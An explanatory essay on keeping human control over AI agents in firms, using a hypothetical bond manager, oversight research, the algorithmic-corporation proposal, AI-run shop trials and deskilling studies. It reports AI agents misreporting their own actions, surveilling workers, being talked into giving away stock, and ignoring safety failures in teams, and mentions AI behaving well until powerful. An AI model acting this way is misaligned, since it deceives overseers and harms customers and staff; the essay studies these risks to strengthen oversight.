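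At Tarnbrook, this would mean the committee sets clear goals, keeps the largest decisions for itself and demands reasons for the rest. Its members would not have to be better at picking bonds than the agents. But when judges review an agency's decision, the people challenging it hire their own experts and point out the flaws in its reasons. Nobody does that for a bond fund while it is making money, so at least one person on the staff has to know enough about bonds to recognise a bad reason.

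## The views that limits, monitoring or a new kind of company can replace human judgement

The stricter view requires a firm to have people who could judge its agents' decisions, even if they rarely overrule one. Others think people control a firm as long as they limit what its agents may do and watch the results, much as a board sets a budget and reads the accounts. Still others expect AI agents to run some firms outright, and want the law to create a new kind of company for this purpose.

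### How a limited mandate works

Tarnbrook, the hypothetical manager with six staff and a €2 billion bond fund, could let its agents trade without anyone looking at a trade beforehand. The staff would write a mandate and build it into software between the agents and the market:

1. The agents may buy and sell government bonds and the bonds of large companies, through five approved dealers. The software rejects every other order.
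2. They may trade up to €20 million a day and hold up to 2 per cent of the fund in any one company's bonds.
3. They have no access to the fund's bank account and cannot borrow.
4. The software logs every order, including those it rejects, with the data the agent used.
5. If a bond's price falls by more than 5 per cent in a day, the agents stop trading it and pass the case to a portfolio manager. This step is known as escalation.
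6. The mandate runs out after three months unless the staff renew it, and they can withdraw it at any time.

Software that rejects orders to borrow is more reliable than a prompt telling the agent not to borrow, because it works even if the agent misunderstands or ignores its instructions. Caps must also cover totals, because 40 modest-looking orders of €5 million each would together move a tenth of Tarnbrook's fund.

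Risk caps matter most when agents can take positions larger than their capital. Researchers cited by Fortune (2026) found AI traders with average share positions of 7 to 12 times, and noted that the US stock market has moved by over 9 per cent on seven days since 2000. If the multiples refer to the traders' capital, a 9 per cent fall would lose them 63 per cent of it at 7 times and more than all of it at 12 times. A cap of twice the capital would limit the loss to 18 per cent. Scalable Capital, the broker the article covers, lets customers connect AI assistants to their accounts, but the assistants cannot make payments or withdrawals, and customers must approve each trade.

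The Mills Review lists six building blocks for finance that relies on agents: data, identity, authorisation, payments, liability, and supervision and audit. The list is for agents that act for consumers, but most of it applies equally to a firm's own agents. The data must include the agent's goal as well as market prices and past results, because an agent with the wrong goal will pursue it competently. Authorisation should be "bounded, revocable consent" that the other party to a transaction can verify in real time, because that party needs to know whether the agent is authorised to take the action and whether the authorisation is still in force.

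The UK does not yet have the infrastructure for this. It has no register of agents' operators, so a firm that receives a payment order from an agent cannot reliably tell whose agent it is. Mills also expects firms that are unsure who would pay for an agent's mistake to demand human confirmation at every step, which would defeat the purpose of a mandate. Mills recommends that the FCA's own AI prepare decisions for human supervisors, but not reach the most autonomous level, at which people only observe.

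### Arca's limits

Arca, the American wealth manager whose agents prepare plans for human advisers, has described much tighter limits than Tarnbrook's. In Neely's summary of an interview with Arca's Aman Singh, the agents work on a client's affairs for up to ten days, for example finding out where the client's money is and planning how to pay a tax bill. A memory for each client records who is responsible for what, and a log records every change by a person or a machine. The agents cannot move money, sell assets or write to the client, and Singh says the software enforces these restrictions and leaves the agents no choice. An adviser then reviews, adjusts and carries out the finished plan.

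Arca's clients do not deal with its AI directly, according to InvestmentNews' *AI-enabled RIA Arca raises $64M, works with an Anthropic client*. InvestmentNews' *Arca taps Altruist's real-time API as AI-native RIA scales past $1 billion* (2026) reports that Arca managed more than $1 billion by September 2026. But in May it had bought a firm that managed about $682 million, so its agents may not have worked on most of that money for long.

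This is the company's own account, and nobody outside it appears to have tested the limits. Neely still admires the design because limits written in code do not depend on anyone staying attentive day after day. Arca can set such tight limits because its advisers handle execution. Tarnbrook bought its agents to trade, so it could not copy the design without taking that job away from them.

### Oversight before the agent acts

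The most developed argument for control by mandate comes from a philosophy paper, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026). Its example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She gains little from the agent if she approves each reply, but if she only looks at monthly patterns, she may learn too late that it has been revealing unpublished results.

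Baum and colleagues propose that the human overseer do most of her work before and after the agent acts. She first writes a "normative agenda" of rules, values and conditions for escalation. After the agent has acted within it, she reads the logs and the agent's justifications and revises the agenda. The idea builds on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising machines, which divides the job into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning for next time. Monitoring gets harder as the machine does more by itself, so Baum and colleagues put more of the effort into planning, teaching and learning.

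The agenda includes values because an agent can get every small decision right and still pursue the wrong aim. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly but put speed first when its driver wanted a safe trip. Similarly, Tarnbrook's agents might respect every cap but take as much risk as the caps allow, even though the investors are pensioners who want a steady income. Human portfolio managers pick up such aims from their training and conversations at work. Baum and colleagues think a firm cannot rely on an AI agent to do the same, so it has to write the aims down.

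Limits and monitoring can fail in four ways. The staff at Tarnbrook might forget to limit bonds that are hard to sell (a failure of specification), or they might choose the right limit but program it per bond instead of per company (translation). The agents might find a way around the limit (compliance), or the staff might read the logs without noticing a problem (inspection). Whoever sets the agenda must answer morally for the outcome, even if they are not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions.

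This approach still requires human judgement, but at a different time. Tarnbrook's staff would have to understand bonds to write a good agenda and, later, to recognise a bad trade in the logs. Baum and colleagues also allow for intervention while the agent is working, when the agenda's conditions call for it. In practice, their proposal is closer to the stricter view than to the idea that limits can replace expertise.

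### What limits miss

Neely's main objection to Arca's model is that an agent that prepares a plan also shapes the choice. If the agent considers ten ways to pay a tax bill and presents three, the adviser chooses only among those three, yet the log records the decision as human. A firm could reduce this influence by making the agent list the options it discarded, or by sometimes having an adviser start from the raw figures.

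Escalation has a similar weakness, because an agent that decides which cases to escalate can miss the ones that matter. Suppose it escalates 20 cases out of 1,000, and ten of the other 980 contain a serious mistake. If staff check a random 50 of those 980, they have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. After four such batches, the chance is nearly 90 per cent. Sampling is therefore a remedy that takes little staff time, provided that staff recognise a mistake when they see one.

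It is also hard to write a limit against a failure that nobody has imagined. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) experiment, AI agents ran a small snack shop in the company's offices. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which nobody writing a mandate for such a shop would have thought to forbid. The agents were enthusiastic until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

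Defenders of mandates can reply that a list of permitted actions works better here than a list of banned ones. A shop agent that could only buy and resell goods could not have signed the contract. A cap on losses also protects the firm from failures it did not foresee, at least if the damage is financial and not a breach of the law. But an agent with a narrow list also misses good opportunities that nobody foresaw.

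Limits are even less effective against small, recurring losses. If Tarnbrook's agents trade €20 million a day and pay 0.2 per cent too much on each trade, they lose €40,000 a day without exceeding any cap. Over 250 trading days that comes to €10 million, or 0.5 per cent of the fund. This loss would take as long to show in the fund's returns as skill does, but someone who compared the prices in the log with other dealers' quotes could find it within weeks.

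### AI agents that check one another

A firm with too few people to read the logs might have other agents read them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared how well agents look after safety in a team with how well the same model does so alone. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

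The researchers made it impossible to meet both the safety and cost goals, so the agents had to choose between them. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even if software treated 27 of those 28 and discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient.

In some runs a single agent wrote the software, and in others a project-manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was about 59 percentage points lower when the team wrote it than when the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for the two next most affected models, and 5 points or less for the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap,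 at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm therefore cannot predict how safely a team of agents will behave from tests of one agent, or from the team's record on a different task.

The main explanation for the sepsis results was diffusion of responsibility, group members' tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often. When they noticed that it would miss patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, excuse it or treat it as another agent's job. The FCA describes something similar in the Woodford case, where the delegate regarded the fund's liquidity as the manager's concern.

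Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap on the sepsis task, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap either. The table shows the researchers' estimates for the other arrangements, across all five models.

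| Arrangement | Gain in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Part of the gain explained by more testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with one agent as safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 62% |

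The safety lead was responsible for the whole system and was allowed to change any part of it. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the software, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts. Using the lead and the document together was also the most reliable remedy on the news task, although it only partly closed the gap for one model. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, adding an independent ethics lead raised the ethical scores of teams of an older model above the single agent's.

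The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. A Claude model with access to each run's outcome classified the agents' behaviour from transcripts, though it had to quote evidence for each finding. On the news task, the same behaviour consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Also, all the agents were Claude models.

The results favour the view that agents can do some of the monitoring, since the successful safety lead was an AI agent. Tarnbrook would do better to make one agent responsible for the fund's total risk, with the power to block trades, than to add a chain of reviewers. But the researchers knew which test patients had sepsis, so they could measure how well each remedy worked. A fund has no comparable set of known answers for its bonds, and someone would still have to judge whether the risk agent was doing its job.

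### The algorithmic corporation

All these arrangements leave people in charge of the firm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a legal form for firms that AI agents manage. They start from the difficulty of establishing which AI did what. In their example, a household assistant makes 17 copies of itself to speed up an internet connection and brings in other companies' agents. Months later, the police find that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one is to blame or even how many there were.

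Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which is run by AI agents but owned by people whom the law requires to be identifiable. Like any company, it can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. It acts through a unique digital certificate, which the owner gives to an AI manager. The manager can pass limited permissions to other agents, such as the power to buy supplies. An action without the certificate is not legally the A-corp's, so a supplier can check whom it is dealing with. This would fill much the same gap Mills found in the UK, where nobody can verify an agent's operator.

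If the A-corp causes harm, it pays damages from its own assets. The owners may also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented it. Arbel and colleagues expect the threat of damages to influence the agents directly, because an agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal. An AI manager would therefore avoid breaking the law or sharing the certificate with agents that have other aims. A-corps with careless managers would run out of money and disappear. The argument does not require the agents to be conscious or to care about the law.

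An A-corp would fail most of the letter-box questions by design, since it need not employ anyone who can judge its decisions. It could not manage a fund in the EU, where two human beings must conduct the manager's business. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, also requires directors to be human. The proposal would therefore need new legislation, and Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption would not be enough.

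### Businesses that lose their owners

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Frank Fagan considers a business that no longer has an identifiable owner. A program might collect articles from the web, send them to subscribers as a newsletter, take payments and pay its own server bills. If the record of its owner disappeared, it could keep running. Some people might deliberately hide their ownership to avoid tax, which would give their businesses an advantage over those with known owners.

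Fagan would apply two old rules of property law, accession and first possession. Under accession, if a program can be traced to its creator, the creator would own it and what it produces, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. Under first possession, if the program is untraceable and runs on a large cloud provider's servers, the first person to gain access and take custody would own it. When a program is not worth taking over, the government or a charity could offer a bounty. The economist Tyler Cowen, by contrast, thinks nobody owns agents that other agents create without instructions.

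These rules would give someone a reason to take charge and give the tax authority someone to bill, but they would not ensure that the new owner understands the business. A reward for being first to gain access could tempt thieves to make a program look ownerless. Customers who lost money before the new owner took over would still need someone to sue. If the new owner had to pay for earlier harms, though, fewer people would come forward.

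### Who would pay, and who could correct the firm?

The A-corp's incentives depend on how likely it is to be caught. Suppose it could gain £1 million by misleading customers, the damages would be £5 million, and the chance of a successful lawsuit is 10 per cent. The expected damages are only £500,000, so an A-corp that considered only its assets would mislead the customers. Human managers face the same calculation, but they may also fear prison or disgrace, or think that misleading customers is wrong. The threat of damages is even weaker for an agent with a short-term goal. If it only has to complete a sale by Friday, it has little reason to protect money it would need later.

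An A-corp with few assets, like a thinly funded fund manager, could not pay large damages. The problem might be worse with A-corps, because one owner could set up a hundred of them with £1,000 each. Compulsory insurance or minimum capital would help. A rule that makes owners responsible only for harm they could reasonably have prevented may also protect an owner who knows little about the business more than one who follows it closely. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring owners to monitor the business.

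Correcting an A-corp would be harder than suing one. An owner who can take back the certificate could stop the business, but would first have to notice a problem and then find someone else to run it. Courts can seize assets after a lawsuit. The market removes badly run firms only after customers or creditors have lost money, and a firm can also profit from harming people who never find out. One objection that Arbel and colleagues address is that AI systems might behave well only until they have enough power to stop doing so.

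### What happened when AI ran businesses

The A-corp argument depends on AI managers looking after money. Since 2025 the startup Andon Labs has tested whether they do in real businesses. It began with the shop in Anthropic's office and within a year was running stores and cafés (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

| Trial | AI models | Money made or lost |
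|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money over time |
| Project Vend, phase two, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Café in Stockholm, from April 2026 | Google Gemini | $5,700 in sales and over $16,000 spent by mid-May; still no profit in November |
| Andon Market, San Francisco, from April 2026 | Anthropic and Google models | Started with $100,000; losing money in September |
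| 15 online businesses, November to December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | All lost money in 77 hours |

In the first phase of Project Vend, the agent Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss and turned down $100 for a product worth $15, according to The Decoder. In the second phase, Anthropic gave it newer models, records of each item's cost, and a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic thinks the procedure was among the most effective changes. This is good evidence that a well-designed mandate helps, though several things changed at once.

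Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes messaged each other through the night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the chief executive might have been a hindrance, because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

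Both agents were also easy to manipulate. Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee had become chief executive. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded another of the vending machines to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). These customers were looking for weaknesses, as some customers of a real business do.

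The physical shops had more trouble with memory and planning. The Stockholm café's agent, Mona, obtained permits and arranged electricity, then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It sometimes ordered bread too late for sandwiches. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) relays Andon Labs' explanation that the agent forgot past orders once they fell outside the text it could process at one time. The early losses included setup costs, but *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

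KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Andon Market's agent, Luna, had a three-year lease and predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Luna made mistakes with staff schedules and ordered too much. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done, monitored employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

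The newest trial used much stronger models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account and no human help. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, so leaving the money in the bank would have beaten all three models. But three days is too short to judge a new business, and many human founders would also have lost money. The trial is better evidence of how these models start a business than of how they would run an established one.

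Profit would not settle the question of control. In most of the earlier trials, people could still correct the agents. Claudius could not pay for anything without a human check, and its overseers had to reinstate Seymour after the supposed election. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. An algorithmic corporation could leave that review to another agent, but the one trial with an AI chief executive gives little reason to expect that the second agent would catch the first one's mistakes.

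## Whether people can supervise work they no longer do

Someone at a firm has to notice when its AI agents go wrong, unless the agents run the firm entirely by themselves. At Tarnbrook, two portfolio managers do this. They learned to judge bonds by choosing them, which the agents now do instead. Tarnbrook can rely on limits and monitoring for many years if reading logs and checking 20 trades a week keeps the managers' judgement sharp. Otherwise, the firm will slowly lose the expertise that Article 82(a) requires, even though the same two people still work there.

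### How expertise could fade

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined this concern long before AI agents, using automated industrial plants and some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers often automate a plant because they consider its operator unreliable. They then leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails, and both tasks require skills that the operator now rarely uses.

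An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and keeps correcting. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the plant run may perform like a beginner. Operators also take over mainly when something unusual has happened, and then they need more skill than normal.

Knowledge also fades without use, because people most easily recall what they use often. They learn how an industrial plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience. The first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand, but later supervisors would not have that experience.

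A firm with AI agents could lose expertise in the same ways. Its experienced staff get less practice, and its junior staff never do the work their seniors learned from. Checking the agents' work depends on the same expertise, so it does not avoid the problem. A portfolio manager who has forgotten how to read a company's accounts can still confirm that a trade was within its limits, but cannot tell whether the company is likely to repay its debts.

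Constant watching cannot make up for lost expertise. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can watch effectively for rare events for only about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms can detect such events, as long as someone knows what should set them off.

### Experienced doctors who used AI

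The most discussed evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examines four Polish clinics that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares 795 non-AI examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who averaged almost 28 years' experience, performed both sets. Their detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4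 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the two groups of patients differed, and that adjusting for the known differences may not have fully corrected for this. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

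A larger trial in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. Among seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well after using AI as before.

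The timing may explain why the two studies disagree. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss might therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the AI much, since they gained nothing from it.

For a firm with AI agents, the Polish clinics are the closer comparison, because the firm plans to keep its agents. After AI was introduced, the doctors there still did nearly half of their examinations (648 of 1,382) without it. If AI did cause the drop, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Three months is a very short time to forget a skill built up over decades, so it seems more likely that the doctors looked less carefully. That would still be a serious problem for a firm, because inattentive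 supervisors also miss errors.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes the study's results as reassuring because doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall over three years. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve with experience over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill.

### Learning a new skill with AI help

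The doctors already had their skills before they started using AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested people who were still learning. In this randomised trial, which Anthropic supported, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none had used before. Half could ask an AI chat assistant for help, including the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

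The AI group scored 50 per cent on average, and the group without AI scored 67 per cent. The gap was largest for debugging (finding and explaining errors in code), a skill that anyone supervising AI-written code needs. The programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think resolving those errors taught them more. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

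How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four programmers who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Four who repeatedly had it check or fix their code took 31 minutes and scored 24 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the differences may partly reflect who was in each group.

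The trial lasted about an hour and covered one library, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The result therefore concerns people learning something new, whatever their experience. Anthropic expects agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does because they leave the person even less to do. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

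Other studies suggest the same, but their designs are weaker. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI help on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round. But people who were already struggling may have asked for more help, so the AI may not have caused all of the difference.

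### What Anthropic's own engineers noticed

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about working with Claude. They used Claude in about 60 per cent of their work, but more than half thought they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it. Some worried that using Claude too much could erode the coding skills they need to use it well, a problem the company calls the "paradox of supervision".

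One engineer said that people who track down a fault themselves learn how the whole system works, because they also read code and documents that turn out to be irrelevant to the fault. They miss this when Claude goes straight to the cause. Another engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of idea a talented beginner might have and only experienced people would recognise as a problem.

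Others were not worried. One expected lost skills to come back if needed, and another doubted that coding would return to the way it was before AI. A third thought testing ideas faster had sped up their learning.

The survey recorded the engineers' impressions, and nobody tested their skills. The participants were not anonymous, they worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and those with strong views were probably more likely to reply. Claude has since come to write most of the company's code, so the engineers probably get much less practice now than when they answered.

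### Where the next experts would come from

Anthropic's senior engineers had at least learned to code without AI. One said they would worry more about their skills if they were early in their career. Another was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but said those colleagues now got better answers and learned faster.

Accountants have similar concerns. *How accountants learn judgment in the age of AI* (Runyon, 2026) argues that junior accountants used to learn judgement by working closely with senior ones, and that automation, hybrid work and offshoring are breaking up this apprenticeship. The article offers opinion rather than measurement, and Runyon writes for Thomson Reuters, which sells software to accountants.

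Interviews with recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* (2026) provide some direct evidence. Some who used AI, especially junior recruiters, felt afraid or unable to do parts of the job without it. A more senior recruiter said his team had used an AI-written scoring guide without reviewing it, and that this led to inappropriate rankings of candidates. But some recruiters also used AI to learn new skills.

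A firm's habits may affect whether its staff can supervise AI's work. *Navigating Professional Skepticism in the Age of AI*, a study of junior auditors in Sweden, found that reinforcement from the firm affects whether they develop their own judgement or gradually defer to the tool. Where the firm offered little beyond initial training, the outcome depended on the auditor's disposition.

*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) leaves open whether finance firms will hire fewer juniors or give them harder work. Hiring fewer would save money now but could leave firms with too few experienced people later, unless they find another way to train people.

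Tarnbrook shows how easily a firm can overlook this. Suppose a portfolio manager trains for ten years and then works for 20. To keep two portfolio managers, the firm needs a new one every ten years on average, so it must always have one trainee, even if no trainee ever leaves. None of Tarnbrook's six staff is a trainee, so it relies on other firms to train its future supervisors. If those firms also relied on others, there would eventually be a shortage, but it would take years to appear because the people already trained would still be working.

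### Do supervisors need to be able to do the work?

Managers have long supervised specialists whose work they could not do. A hospital director may be unable to perform surgery, and few airline executives can fly a plane. They judge specialists by their results, qualifications and reputation among other specialists. By this argument, Tarnbrook's staff could forget how to pick bonds and still supervise agents well, as long as they learned new skills such as setting limits, designing tests and recognising unusual behaviour.

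History offers some support for the idea that people can supervise work they no longer do. Anthropic's engineers compared AI with earlier programming languages that managed a computer's memory automatically. Most programmers stopped learning to do this themselves, and software development carried on. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* likewise weighs the few signs of lost skill against a large body of research on earlier technologies that points the other way.

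The comparison with managers is weaker than it looks, because a hospital director who doubts a surgeon can ask another surgeon, in the hospital or elsewhere in the profession. Tarnbrook could similarly pay an outside bond analyst to review its agents' trades every month. That might satisfy an ordinary standard of good management, though a regulator applying Article 82(a) would probably want the expertise inside the firm. The arrangement would also stop working if most firms let their analysts go, because too few would be left to hire.

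The new skills of supervising agents may also depend on the old skills of doing the work. Someone testing whether an agent recognises a company in trouble has to know what such a company looks like. The engineer's example of a dangerous proposal from Claude suggests the same, because it took experience of doing the work to spot the flaw.

Existing studies do not show how much skill people will lose when AI agents do their work. The studies that found a loss lasted from an hour to a few months and involved narrow tasks, such as spotting adenomas or using one software library. None measured whether a fund manager or lender supervises AI agents worse after years away from the work. But a firm that waits for such evidence may lose its experts in the meantime, and replacing them could take a decade.

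### When the agent is better than its supervisor

Staff may not be able to spot the errors of an agent that makes better decisions than they do. Bainbridge thought a person in this position "has been given an impossible task". A computer can consider more factors than a person, and faster, so the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the firm installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is doubtful that the same judgement can reliably check the computer's decisions.

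Some errors, though, are much easier to spot than to avoid. Tarnbrook's staff can compare the price an agent paid with other dealers' quotes, or check that it read the latest accounts, without being better investors than the agent. Anthropic's engineers preferred to give Claude this kind of work, which takes much less effort to check than to do. Judging whether a bond is worth its price is harder because the checker has to repeat most of the analysis.

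Even there, a weaker judge can be useful. Suppose that each trade is either sound or flawed, that the agent judges 95 per cent of trades correctly, and that a portfolio manager who judges the same trades independently is right 80 per cent of the time. The agent makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 trades. The portfolio manager will disagree with it when exactly one of them is wrong:

(0.95 × 0.20) + (0.05 × 0.80) = 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23

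They disagree on 230 trades, and the agent is wrong in 40 of them. Overruling it every time would be a bad policy, since the agent is right in the other 190. But those 230 trades contain four-fifths of its mistakes, so they are the right ones to investigate further. The benefit shrinks as the manager's skill fades:

| Share of trades the manager judges correctly | Disagreements in 1,000 trades | Agent's mistakes among them (out of 50) | Disagreements in which the agent is wrong |
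|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 230 | 40 | 17% |
| 60% | 410 | 30 | 7% |
| 50% (guessing) | 500 | 25 | 5% |

A manager who is guessing disagrees with the agent more than twice as often as a skilled manager does, but these disagreements don't help identify the agent's errors. The agent is wrong in 5 per cent of them, the same rate as across all trades. A firm that measured supervision by counting objections would rate this manager highest.

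The calculation also assumes that the manager and the agent make unrelated mistakes. If the manager has learned about bonds mainly from the agent's explanations, both will tend to be wrong about the same trades, and the manager will catch fewer errors. An overseer therefore needs a source of knowledge other than the agent, and this may matter more than matching the agent's skill.

More information from AI does not necessarily help either. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate in reports they wrote with an AI platform. The information in the reports was no worse, and the study attributes the decline to the difficulty of processing so much of it. Even skilled supervisors could have the same difficulty with long explanations from dozens of agents.

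### Ways to keep expertise

The most direct remedy is to keep doing some of the work without AI. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Airline pilots train regularly in simulators, and in 2013, after an increase in manual flying errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have them fly by hand more often in suitable conditions. These measures show that a safety-conscious industry takes fading skills seriously, but they don't show how much practice an investment firm would need.

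Some of Anthropic's engineers already practise this way, occasionally doing tasks themselves that they know Claude could do. Tarnbrook could have its portfolio managers run €40 million, or 2 per cent of the fund, without agents. If the agents would have earned half a percentage point more a year on that money, the practice would cost investors €200,000 a year, or 0.01 per cent of the fund. The managers would make real decisions and see how they turned out, which is how Bainbridge thought people learn. Given the Polish results, the firm should not assume that this would be enough, and should also test whether it works.

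A firm can test whether managers are still able to supervise agents by having them make their own decisions on a random sample of the agents' cases. Managers must record their answers before seeing the agents', or their errors will no longer be independent. Repeating every decision this way would defeat the purpose of using agents and could make results worse. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Sampling keeps the extra work small, and over time the record shows whether a manager's disagreements still help identify the agents' errors.

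Planted errors can test the same ability faster because the examiner already knows the answers. But Bainbridge warned against artificially making an automatic system fail more often, since operators would stop trusting it. A firm can reduce this danger by planting the errors in copies of old trades and telling staff it is an exercise. Like all simulations, these exercises can only include faults someone has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended training people in general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses.

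Rotating people between manual work and supervision would give more of them practice. At Tarnbrook, one portfolio manager could run the €40 million by hand while the other supervised the agents, and they could swap every six months. A trainee could start with the manual portfolio and learn to supervise later. None of the studies of doctors, programmers or engineers tested rotation, so the case for it depends on Bainbridge's argument that knowledge comes from use. Rotation would also be hard for a firm with only one expert.

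Requiring a minimum number of qualified staff protects a firm against sudden departures. Such requirements made Irish fund managers hire more people, but there is little evidence that supervision improved. When AI agents do the work, a qualification earned years ago could be an even worse guide to whether someone can still do it, so the minimum should count only people who have recently shown that they can.

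Some evidence suggests that tests without AI can identify such people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers on a practice website from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, those who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this was not true of users linked to elite contests. Among newer programmers who qualified for one of those contests, those who shifted more towards AI-style practice did better when AI was not allowed. The study's explanation is that qualifying without AI selects people who learn from AI over those who use it to avoid learning. The data cannot prove this, but they suggest that a firm could let its juniors use AI freely and still require them to pass an unaided test before they supervise an agent.

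## When a human approval counts as a decision

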